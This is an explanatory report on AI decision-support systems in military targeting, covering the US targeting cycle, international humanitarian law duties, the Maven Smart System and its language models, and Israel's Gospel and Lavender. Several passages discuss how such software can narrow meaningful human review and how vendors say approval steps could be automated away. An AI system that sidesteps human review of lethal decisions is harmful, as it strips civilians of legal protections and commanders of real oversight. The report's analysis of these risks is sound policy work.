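# AI Decision-Support Systems in Military Targeting and the Legal Duties of Attackers

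## How is a target chosen, and what does the law require of the attacker?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a human, who makes the formal decision. Armed forces use these systems to propose targets, rank them, match weapons to them and estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. The recommendations go to analysts, planners and commanders, who follow an established procedure for choosing targets and have duties under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, which US forces call the law of war. Both the procedure and the duties predate the software. Debate has centred on the systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza since October 2023 and on the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

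### The six phases

US forces choose, approve, strike and assess targets through the joint targeting cycle. The standard public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). A 2024 edition replaced it, but only holders of a military access card can read current joint publications online (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025). The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still teaches the same six phases as the 2018 edition. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a similar cycle, though the United States recorded ten reservations to it and kept the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations.

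Suppose enemy artillery is shelling US positions, and an analyst suspects the shells are stored in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

In phase 1, before anyone looks at the warehouse, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, states the objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions units may take against it, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. One objective here might be to halve the enemy's artillery fire within a week. Every later step should trace back to an objective, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn planners against "simply servicing a list of targets".

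The warehouse becomes a target in phase 2, target development and prioritisation. Analysts begin with the system it belongs to: the guns, their crews, the trucks, the roads, the depots and the factory. They ask how soon losing each part would affect the guns and how quickly the enemy could replace it. A store that supplies one battery and that the enemy can refill overnight is a poor target even if it is easy to hit. The analysts then open an electronic target folder for the building itself. At the basic stage, NATO requires identification, location, function, significance and description. Function is usually the hardest to establish, because a satellite image gives the size and shape of a roof, but analysts have to infer what lies under it from truck movements, intercepted calls or informants. US doctrine describes functional characteristics as "often difficult to discern".

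Two checks follow, optional vetting and regular validation. In vetting, the commander may ask the intelligence agencies to review targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may serve both military and civilian purposes, but the agencies' answer is not binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and divert effort from the risky cases. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may use force. So an outside agency may never re-examine the analyst's inference about the warehouse unless someone inside the command first recognises it as doubtful.

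As the warehouse moves through phase 2 it passes from list to list.

| List | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Target development nominations | Entities that meet the basic criteria and need more work |
| Candidate target list | Entities in development that still await validation |
| Joint target list | Valid targets with no restrictions on engaging them |
| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits on how forces may engage them, such as a ban on certain munitions |
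| Target nomination list | Targets that a component, such as the air component, puts forward for a set period |
| Joint integrated prioritised target list | The ranked list that the joint force commander approves |
| No-strike list | Objects that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites |

The no-strike list screens out objects that are not targets, but it protects only those that someone has entered on it. The doctrine calls for updating the list continuously with the latest information from the field. A building that has changed from barracks to clinic stays exposed to attack until an analyst records the change. Everything on the restricted list, by contrast, may be attacked within limits.

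In phase 3, capabilities analysis, planners work out how to attack the warehouse. They identify its vulnerable parts, pair those with weapons, discard the pairings that the force cannot or may not use, and estimate the effects of the rest. Calculating how many weapons of which type are needed is called weaponeering. Collateral damage estimation forecasts the civilian harm. A planner might find that one large bomb would certainly destroy the warehouse and wreck the houses across the road, while two small ones at night would probably destroy it and spare most of the street. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that neither "a mechanistic or numeric process" nor a casualty estimate alone will determine whether to strike. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

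Phase 4 is the commander's decision and force assignment. Most people mean this approval when they speak of a human decision to strike. The commander approves, rejects or amends a draft list on which the warehouse is one line. Staff condense the warehouse's folder into a short target brief, and the commander normally hears a summary of the whole plan. A commander who reviews dozens of targets in one meeting relies on the work of phase 2 for the claim that this warehouse holds shells.

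In phase 5, mission planning and force execution, the unit that receives the order plans the attack in detail and carries it out. Because the situation may have changed since the approval, under the doctrine the unit should pay particular attention to positive identification, which relies on observed characteristics such as appearance or electronic signature, and to whether the target is still valid. For a building, this check can be limited, because a pilot can confirm that the roof matches the one in the target folder but usually cannot see whether there are still shells under it.

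Phase 6, combat assessment, examines the damage, how the weapons performed, the harm to civilians and whether to strike again. A chain of secondary explosions would be good evidence that the analyst was right about the warehouse.

The phases overlap and loop back, and staff often work on several at once.

### When the target will not wait

So far the warehouse has gone through deliberate targeting, which deals with planned targets. Some are scheduled for a set time, while others are "on call", meaning the strike is planned but its time has not been set. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period. These may be known targets that did not make the current list, or unexpected ones. If enemy soldiers start loading the shells onto trucks at noon, tomorrow night's strike on the warehouse is pointless and the trucks become dynamic targets.

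US forces then follow a sequence of six steps inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. NATO inserts "exploit" before the last. For the trucks it would run like this:

- Find: a drone detects the convoy, and staff judge whether it is a potential target, a protected object, or something still unknown.
- Fix: operators focus sensors on it to confirm its identity and exact position, and estimate how long it will remain open to attack.
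- Track: they keep it in view, and go back a step if they lose it.
- Target: staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate collateral damage, choose a weapon and obtain approval.
- Engage: the order goes out and the unit attacks.
- Assess: observers make a first estimate of the damage.

The "target" step compresses much of phases 2 to 4 of deliberate targeting into a short time. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the same general standards of diligence and rigour apply, although staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they strike it. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves a good deal to judgement. Under the doctrine, a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete the first five steps itself, with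 "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

### The attacker's duties

Being on a target list does not make the warehouse lawful to attack. NATO states that, within an armed conflict, the word "target" does not imply that forces may lawfully engage something, and that a legal assessment must come before any engagement. The main written source for that assessment is Additional Protocol I (AP I), a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

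Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, such as a bombardment that treats a whole town as one target when it contains several separate ones. Article 52 prohibits attacks on civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

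An ammunition store in use by the enemy easily passes both tests. It is harder to judge whether an object still passes them at the time of the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of enemy troops who take up position in a school, shop or museum. The building is then a military objective if attacking it offers a definite advantage, and it may stop being one when the troops leave. A warehouse may also stop being one once the ammunition is removed, so a target folder compiled in March is weak evidence that a building is a military objective in June.

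Governments disagree about some parts of these rules, and the United States often takes the more permissive side. Its doctrine counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, while acknowledging that the treaty definition does not use that wording. Many other states and lawyers reject that reading. AP I also requires attackers who are in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian, and that a normally civilian object such as a house or school is not in military use. In its reservations to the 2021 NATO text, the United States denied that customary law contains any such presumption, arguing that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Department of Defense partly reversed this position in July 2023, when it revised its Law of War Manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates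 otherwise.

If half of a warehouse holds shells and the other half holds the town's grain, the building is still a military objective, but the attacker must count the expected loss of the grain when assessing proportionality. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty gives no ratio or method of calculation for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which are different in kind and which the attacker can only forecast.

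Article 57 adds the precautions in attack. It imposes a general duty of constant care to spare civilians in military operations, and then obliges attackers to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, so as to avoid civilian harm and in any event minimise it;
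- refrain from launching an attack if they should expect excessive harm;
- cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive;
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit;
- choose, among targets that offer a similar military advantage, the one whose attack should endanger civilians least.

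How much an attacker must do depends largely on the word "feasible", which AP I does not define. The usual definition comes from a later treaty on mines and booby-traps, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which both the United States and Israel are parties. It defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. An army with a drone overhead and six hours to spare can therefore be required to check more than a platoon under fire. The legal term is largely unrelated to the "feasibility assessment" in phase 3, where planners assess whether the force is able and permitted to use a particular weapon on a particular target.

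The duties apply at different points in the targeting cycle. Verification happens mainly in target development and again just before the strike. Weapons are chosen during capabilities analysis, and the estimate made then informs the commander's judgement of proportionality in phase 4. The duty to cancel lasts until impact, or at least until nobody can stop the weapon. No single person carries out all these duties, and the officer who approves the strike depends on work that others did days or months before.

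### Who is bound

More than 170 states are parties to AP I. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it, Iran also signed without ratifying, and Israel has not signed. The treaty itself therefore does not bind the attacker in either of the two cases at the centre of the debate.

Customary law closes most of the gap. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law, and it binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. States widely accept distinction, proportionality and the core precautions as customary rules, both in wars between states and in wars with armed groups. Their application to both kinds of war matters for Gaza, where lawyers disagree about how to classify the conflict. Israel accepts these principles as custom, and its Supreme Court applied them in a 2006 case on targeted killings. US doctrine commits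 American forces to the law of war in all armed conflicts, "however such conflicts are characterized", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's wording on proportionality closely follows Article 51(5)(b). Some details remain open, such as the presumption in case of doubt and how much checking custom requires beyond the core duty to verify.

### What the attacker could know

Lawyers judge an attack on the information reasonably available to the attacker at the time. The classic authority is a 1948 case in which a US military tribunal at Nuremberg cleared the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, laying waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark. He had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal found that the facts as they appeared to him could honestly have led him to think the destruction necessary. Several states, including the United Kingdom, attached statements to the same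 effect when they ratified AP I. For objects with both a military and a civilian function, NATO similarly says that commanders must decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time.

In the warehouse example, if the enemy emptied the building the evening before and a displaced family moved in after dark, where no sensor could have shown them, a strike that kills them is a tragedy but may well be lawful. The answer changes if the attacker's own headquarters had photographs from the previous week showing families queueing there for food, and nobody looked at them. That information was reasonably available, and a commander cannot rely on ignorance that a feasible check would have corrected. An attacker who bombs the building on a hunch, without trying to check when there was time, has breached the duty to verify even if the building turns out to be full of shells.

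Whether the software's recommendation was correct therefore does not by itself determine whether a strike is lawful. The legal questions concern what the people involved knew, what they could have found out, and what they did about it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Computers were part of this procedure well before the current wave of AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe target databases, automated searches and weaponeering programs, and classify all of these as "decision support technology". They encourage commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where possible, but warn in the same appendix against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

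Unlike these older tools, an AI-DSS uses methods such as machine learning and large language models, which can process and combine many sources of data at once. In a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the possible functions of decision-support systems into describing, predicting and recommending. In the warehouse example, software might flag unusual truck traffic at night, forecast the next delivery, or nominate the building as a target.

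An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS). First, autonomous weapons operate only when forces carry out a mission, whereas an AI-DSS can feed into nearly every stage of the targeting cycle. Second, an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision that people made earlier in general terms, while an AI-DSS gives a person information for making a specific decision. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will therefore attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by an AI-DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

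Yet the same authors doubt that the categories are distinct in practice. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages without the operator. The hardware is identical in both modes, so the system's category at a given moment depends on its settings, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements.

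Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the assumption that an AI-DSS is harmless because it merely assists. Their argument applies even if the system is never switched to automatic. Citing reported Israeli practice since October 2023, they argue that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They add that speed, system error and cognitive bias can all distort human oversight.

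Most of what a commander knows about a target in phase 4 comes from phases 2 and 3, and a system that ranks potential targets also influences which ones people look at. Human approval at the end does little to correct a mistake about what a building is for, unless the person approving has the time, information and inclination to question it. But that person can still refuse, whereas an autonomous weapon offers no equivalent moment between selecting a target and attacking it. Dorsey and Bo also rely on reported use, so their case is only as strong as the reporting on how Israeli officers worked with the systems. The distinction from an autonomous weapon is meaningful if officers reopen the target folder and reject bad nominations. But when software has picked the warehouse out of ten thousand buildings, drafted the target brief, proposed the bomb and estimated the deaths, the commander's formal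 decision rests on a description of the building that no person may have checked.

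## What do AI systems do at each stage of targeting?

Software can already do part of this work on a target such as the warehouse. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, picks out objects in imagery, gathers records about a place, proposes aircraft and weapons, passes on the order and shows staff the damage. Its single map draws on many separate programs that use quite different methods. Public information about them is incomplete. Officials have demonstrated some functions on video, and Palantir, which builds the platform, claims others in its own documents. Much of what newspapers reported during the 2026 war with Iran came from unnamed sources.

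### Rules, classifiers and language models

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes older decision-support tools as rule-based, meaning that programmers write the steps in advance and the same input always gives the same output. One example it gives is a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A no-strike check can also work this way, by comparing a target's coordinates with those on the list and raising an alert if they are close. If the clinic next to the warehouse is missing from the list, the check will miss it every time, and an investigator can later find out exactly why.

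Engineers train a classifier to recognise a missile launcher from a large number of images that people have labelled, rather than by writing a rule for what one looks like. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Project Maven, the programme that produced the US platform, used at least four million labelled images of military objects. For a new image, the classifier typically returns a label, a position and a score. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher unless someone has compared scores with what the objects actually were in similar conditions. Engineers choose the score above which a detection appears on the screen, and lowering that threshold shows more launchers but also more lorries that resemble them. Classifiers tend to fail on whatever was rare in the training images, such as snow, a decoy, or a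 type of truck that only local farmers drive.

Large language models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on huge amounts of writing and code. They can summarise dozens of intelligence reports or answer questions typed in plain English. However, they sometimes make fluent statements that none of the reports support or omit important details, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. To check a summary, an analyst has to go back to the reports it was meant to save them from reading, whereas they can check a classifier's detection by looking at the marked object in the image.

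### Project Maven and its platform

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was piling up faster than analysts could watch it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the fullest public account of what followed. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon became the main contractor. Press reports often use "Maven" for both the programme and the Maven Smart System, the software platform that staff use. The programme still includes work outside that platform, notably the computer-vision models that recognise targets automatically and supply some of the platform's data.

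The version of the Project Maven platform at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on the project CSIS draws on. The sources available for targeting include drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and ordinary documents, many of them in formats not designed to work together. Before the platform existed, analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven in its early years, has said that gathering data took 97 per cent of their time and left 3 per cent for analysis.

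That figure is an enthusiast's rough estimate, but it helps explain why officers like the platform. Much of the benefit seems to come from having everything in one place, even without predictions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a compatible conclusion when it studied how similar tools might help resupply ammunition and plan air sorties. It found that the main obstacle was getting data that units kept in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets.

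The Maven Smart System is now part of routine staff work. By March 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and a Pentagon memo that month ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it stable funding. A senior official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

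### Finding and describing the target

Software helps least in phase 1, when the commander sets objectives. A language model can draft options, but someone still has to decide that halving the enemy's artillery fire is worth doing and that striking depots is the way to do it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who saw "operational excellence" in the Iran campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. A platform can help staff find and strike depots efficiently even when destroying them does little to achieve the commander's objective.

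Most of what AI adds in phase 2 comes from vision models. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how a US Army corps used one such tool, Broad Area Surveillance-Targeting, in exercises. After a satellite passes over, algorithms search the optical or radar image for particular classes of object, including missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. The whole staff can see the detections as a live layer on the Maven map and use them to choose areas to watch or to check suspected enemy activity. On drone or satellite video, a yellow box marks a potential target, and blue marks friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts are supposed to review the labels, and the interface lets them do so quickly.

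For the warehouse, this kind of detection would count the trucks and record when they came and went, but it would not detect the shells under the roof. An analyst or another program would have to infer from eleven trucks on Tuesday night that the building is an ammunition store, though a wholesaler's depot might produce much the same traffic.

Fusion is supposed to narrow that gap. According to Defense One, Maven cross-references classified records, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases, with open sources that might include social media. For the warehouse, the software has to establish that a grid reference in an intercept, a street name in an informant's report and a roof in a photograph all refer to the same building. It can use a fixed rule, such as joining any records located within twenty metres of each other, or a trained model that estimates how likely a match is. Either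 method can merge the warehouse with the bakery next door or attach a record that is years out of date, as reportedly happened with the intelligence behind the Minab strike. The fused entry looks more complete than any of the records in it, and a reader may assume it is all current unless the screen shows each record's age.

Some systems then score people or places by how closely their data resemble those of known targets, as Israel's Lavender reportedly does with people in Gaza. The evidence that Maven suggests and ranks targets is second-hand. The Decoder, citing reports in the *Washington Post*, wrote that in the Iran war the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Former officials and people familiar with the campaign gave a different account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said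 that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that fixed sites in Iran would have come from a list that analysts had built over decades.

These accounts may be compatible. A system that retrieves a thirty-year-old database entry, attaches coordinates and ranks it near the top of a list has in one sense "suggested" a target, although people identified the site long ago. Whether analysts or a model identified the site matters for the duty to verify, because analysts should have left a file with their reasoning, however outdated, while a model may have produced only a score.

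The criteria behind a ranking also matter, because attackers have a duty to choose, among similar targets, the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians. A list that ranks depots by military value alone would put the warehouse beside the houses above a slightly smaller depot in open country, and a commander working down the list might never reach the safer one.

### From a detection to an order

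In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform at a Palantir conference. He described how a user turns a detection into a candidate for attack as "left click, right click, left click" (Truthdig, *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*). The nominated target then moves to another part of the program, which generates courses of action.

In phase 3, the software shows the user which aircraft or other weapons are nearby and lets the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Its AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which bombers and munitions to assign, and an algorithm ranks the candidates. The user can then choose one, order the strike and watch the result through the available sensors without leaving the platform. Stanley said that staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and moved detections between them by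 hand.

Much of this matching needs no machine learning. Range, fuel and flying time can be worked out by arithmetic, and a ranking based on them is easy to audit. The choice of inputs is more doubtful. The constraints that CSIS lists from the public demonstrations do not include expected civilian harm. If the recommender in use also leaves it out, a large bomb on an aircraft five minutes away will rank above two small ones half an hour away. The planner will then have to correct the order, because the duty to minimise civilian harm does not favour the fastest option.

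The public record also does not show AI estimating civilian casualties inside Maven. The platform shows information about civilian populations alongside its other data, but Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists six basic capabilities, and none is a casualty estimate, though the list is not exhaustive. Defense One gives the system's core functions as generating targets, matching munitions to them and assessing damage. US planners have long estimated collateral damage with a largely rule-based procedure, in which they take the area a given weapon endangers and look up the buildings and the usual number of people within it. The public record does not show whether a trained model now supplies any of those inputs.

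Stanley's three clicks nominate a target but do not approve it. According to Joshi's account of US practice in Defense One, a nomination in deliberate targeting must still be validated before it reaches the commander, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike. The platform can shorten several of these stages, but the people in them keep their functions.

In dynamic targeting, a small team can use the same screen to go from detecting a target to ordering a strike. Operators can approve or reject targets in the program's Target Workbench, put them in sequence and send messages directly to weapons systems. CSIS mentions no legal review between the choice of an aircraft and the order to strike, though the demonstrators may just have left it out. Still, lawyers who used to see a target because the paperwork came to them now see it only if someone has built legal review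 into the workflow.

The standard measure of the gain comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which found that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using the platform in exercises, matched the output of the best US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. However, an exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison does not establish that the smaller team was right about its targets as often as the larger one. CSIS asserts that the platform speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the productivity figures it gives cannot show that rigor and judgment were preserved.

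Officials insist that people still give the approval in phase 4. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March 2026 video that DefenseScoop reported. He did not name any particular system. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley similarly told the SCSP AI+Expo, a technology conference, that machines process data very fast while the human contributes context, operational skill and "legal intent". But the officer deciding about the warehouse gets most of that context from the same platform. In these statements, neither Cooper nor Stanley specified which records the officer must open first.

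### The strike and the damage

Palantir's representatives have gone further than US officials in describing what the platform could automate in phase 5. They told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that a human operator can approve a target and leave the software to complete the link from sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved target information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said customers could decide how far to automate, within the law.

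These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they do not prove that any armed force fights this way. They are still relevant to the distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons, which depends on settings here as much as it does for the Patriot. If a customer removed the approval step, the same components could select and attack targets without further human action.

AI can also help check targets just before a strike. According to the former officials who spoke to Albergotti, human reviewers go over planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If something looks odd, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes. Such a comparison catches changes that a tired reviewer misses, such as a new wall or a second gate. But in this description the software runs only after a person becomes suspicious, so it doesn't protect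 against a change that nobody notices. Running it on every fixed target would probably cost little compared with the missiles, and it would be one of the clearer ways for AI to help an attacker meet the duty to verify.

In phase 6 the platform shows staff live sensor feeds and helps to assess the damage, a function that predates its language models. Software can compare images from before and after and measure the hole in the warehouse roof, but it cannot identify who was underneath. When staff record "target destroyed", they mean that the building is gone, which does not confirm that it held shells. If engineers later treat such entries as confirmed successes and train or tune a model on them, a mistaken identification will lead the model to pick out more buildings of the same kind.

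### What the language models add

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reports that the company's documents describe one tool for analysing uploaded files, another for building assistants with access to military information, and a third that lets staff make small programs without writing code. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. He said they can also search thousands of detections from the vision models for patterns over time.

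The Pentagon describes a more modest role. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the system can sift through intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. At one point in the Iran war, use reached about 20 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. The Pentagon declined to give examples from the conflict, so the figure doesn't show what the models were used for.

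Reports disagree about how close Claude, the first of these models, came to choosing targets. Defense One concludes that it was an add-on, because Maven's data fusion and damage assessment predate language models. Citing Joshi, the article describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helped coordinate the other modules but did not recommend targets. Albergotti likewise reports that it scanned and summarised documents. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, lists much more ambitious reported uses of AI in Iran, up to evaluating whether an attack would be legal, but does not attribute that use to a particular model.

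The modest version has better support because it fits what officials have described on the record, but it still lets AI influence decisions. A draft course of action is a recommendation, and Palantir's publicity from March 2026 shows an AI agent taking in drone detections and producing "insights and recommendations" about what to do next. Even a plain summary can determine whether a commander approves an attack. Suppose a classifier has mistaken a crane lorry at the warehouse for a launcher, and the fusion software has attached a five-year-old record of the site as army property. A language model that combines both in one smooth paragraph will give the commander what looks like two sources in agreement, with no sign that the first is wrong and the second is out of date.

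The models themselves have changed during 2026. Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. Its terms prohibited use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, but never barred Claude from suggesting targets to a human. The Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use", Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. US forces were still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran after the designation. Stanley said then that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Marine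 Corps told Janes that its version of Maven would not use Claude, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

By September, Maven had finished switching to other models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 per cent of the department's transition was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. At the end of August, Grok and ChatGPT also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's general chatbot portal, which is separate from Maven.

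On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering its options, including asking the full court to review the case.

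Scientific American points out that every AI model fails in its own ways. When the platform changes models, analysts who have learned where the old model's summaries go wrong have to start again, and tests of the old model are little help in predicting the new one's errors. Michael's remarks concern speed and popularity, which don't show how often a summary misstates the intelligence.

### NATO, Britain and Ukraine

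NATO has bought a version of the same platform. The alliance's Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs its large exercises, calls it NATO's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting and began training staff on it in August 2025. *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, by Rozouvan, reports that the deputy commander of the headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, said in March 2026 that his command would receive the system that spring. A shared platform makes it easier for allies to pass targets to one another. It also means that officers can receive detections from another country's model. Those officers have separate legal obligations and may know little about how the model performs.

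Britain is building something similar across its services. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to link sensors, commanders and weapons, and the army had tried out a system called ASGARD in Estonia that spring. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir on AI for military decisions and targeting, and said it could be worth up to £750 million over five years. These are mostly plans and trials, whereas US forces have used Maven throughout a large air campaign.

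Ukrainians developed their main system, Delta, during their war with Russia. It puts drone video and reports from many units onto one battlefield map, and the Ministry of Defence says that an AI tool called Avengers identifies Russian equipment in the video. This is an easier task for a classifier than assessing the warehouse. A tank in a field near the front is a military objective by its nature, and the crew of an attacking drone can often see it on screen before they strike. A building in a town may look the same after an army moves out, so video may not show whether it is still a military objective.

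### Functions, decisions and duties

The table sets Maven's functions beside the decisions that remain with people and the main legal duties at each phase.

| Phase | What the software does | Basis for saying so | What a person decides | Main legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Drafts possible courses of action | Pentagon spokesperson | What to achieve, which targets have priority, who may approve them | Constant care; distinction |
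| 2. Target development | Detects objects and fuses records | Official demonstrations; CSIS; Defense One | What the object is and whether the evidence is current | Distinction; verification |
| 2. Prioritisation | Suggests and ranks targets | Press reports, largely from unnamed sources | Which targets to put forward | Choice of the target that endangers civilians least |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Ranks aircraft and munitions; AI estimates of civilian harm are undocumented | Official demonstrations | Weapon, timing and aim point; whether to trust the harm estimate | Precautions in choosing weapons and tactics |
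| 4. Commander's decision | Presents the target, options and summaries on one screen | Official demonstrations; Palantir documents | Whether to approve, amend or reject | Proportionality; refraining from unlawful attacks |
| 5. Execution | Sends target data to the weapon | Palantir representatives | Whether to attack or call it off | Cancellation or suspension; advance warning |
| 5. Final check | Compares recent images on request | Unnamed former officials | Whether anything has changed since approval | Verification |
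| 6. Assessment | Shows sensor feeds and helps to assess damage | CSIS; Defense One | Whom the strike harmed and whether to strike again | All the duties again before any new attack |

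## How often are the recommendations wrong?

The most detailed public account of errors by a targeting system in war comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an Israeli news site, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The outlets published two investigations of the tools that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The officers estimated that about 10 per cent of the names on one system's list were wrong. That system could be called "90 per cent accurate", but the same phrase can describe very different systems.

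### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to bomb. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, the software processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could, and its recommendations include the homes of people suspected of belonging to Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021. The officers quoted in the article said much more about the Gospel's pace than about its accuracy. One who worked in the army's target-production unit said that staff followed a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets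 they produced.

A wrong recommendation is also hard to define for a building. A former intelligence official told +972 that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can find a way. If one Hamas office is enough to make a recommendation correct, the Gospel will almost never be wrong about a high-rise, and its accuracy will be little evidence that the building is a military objective.

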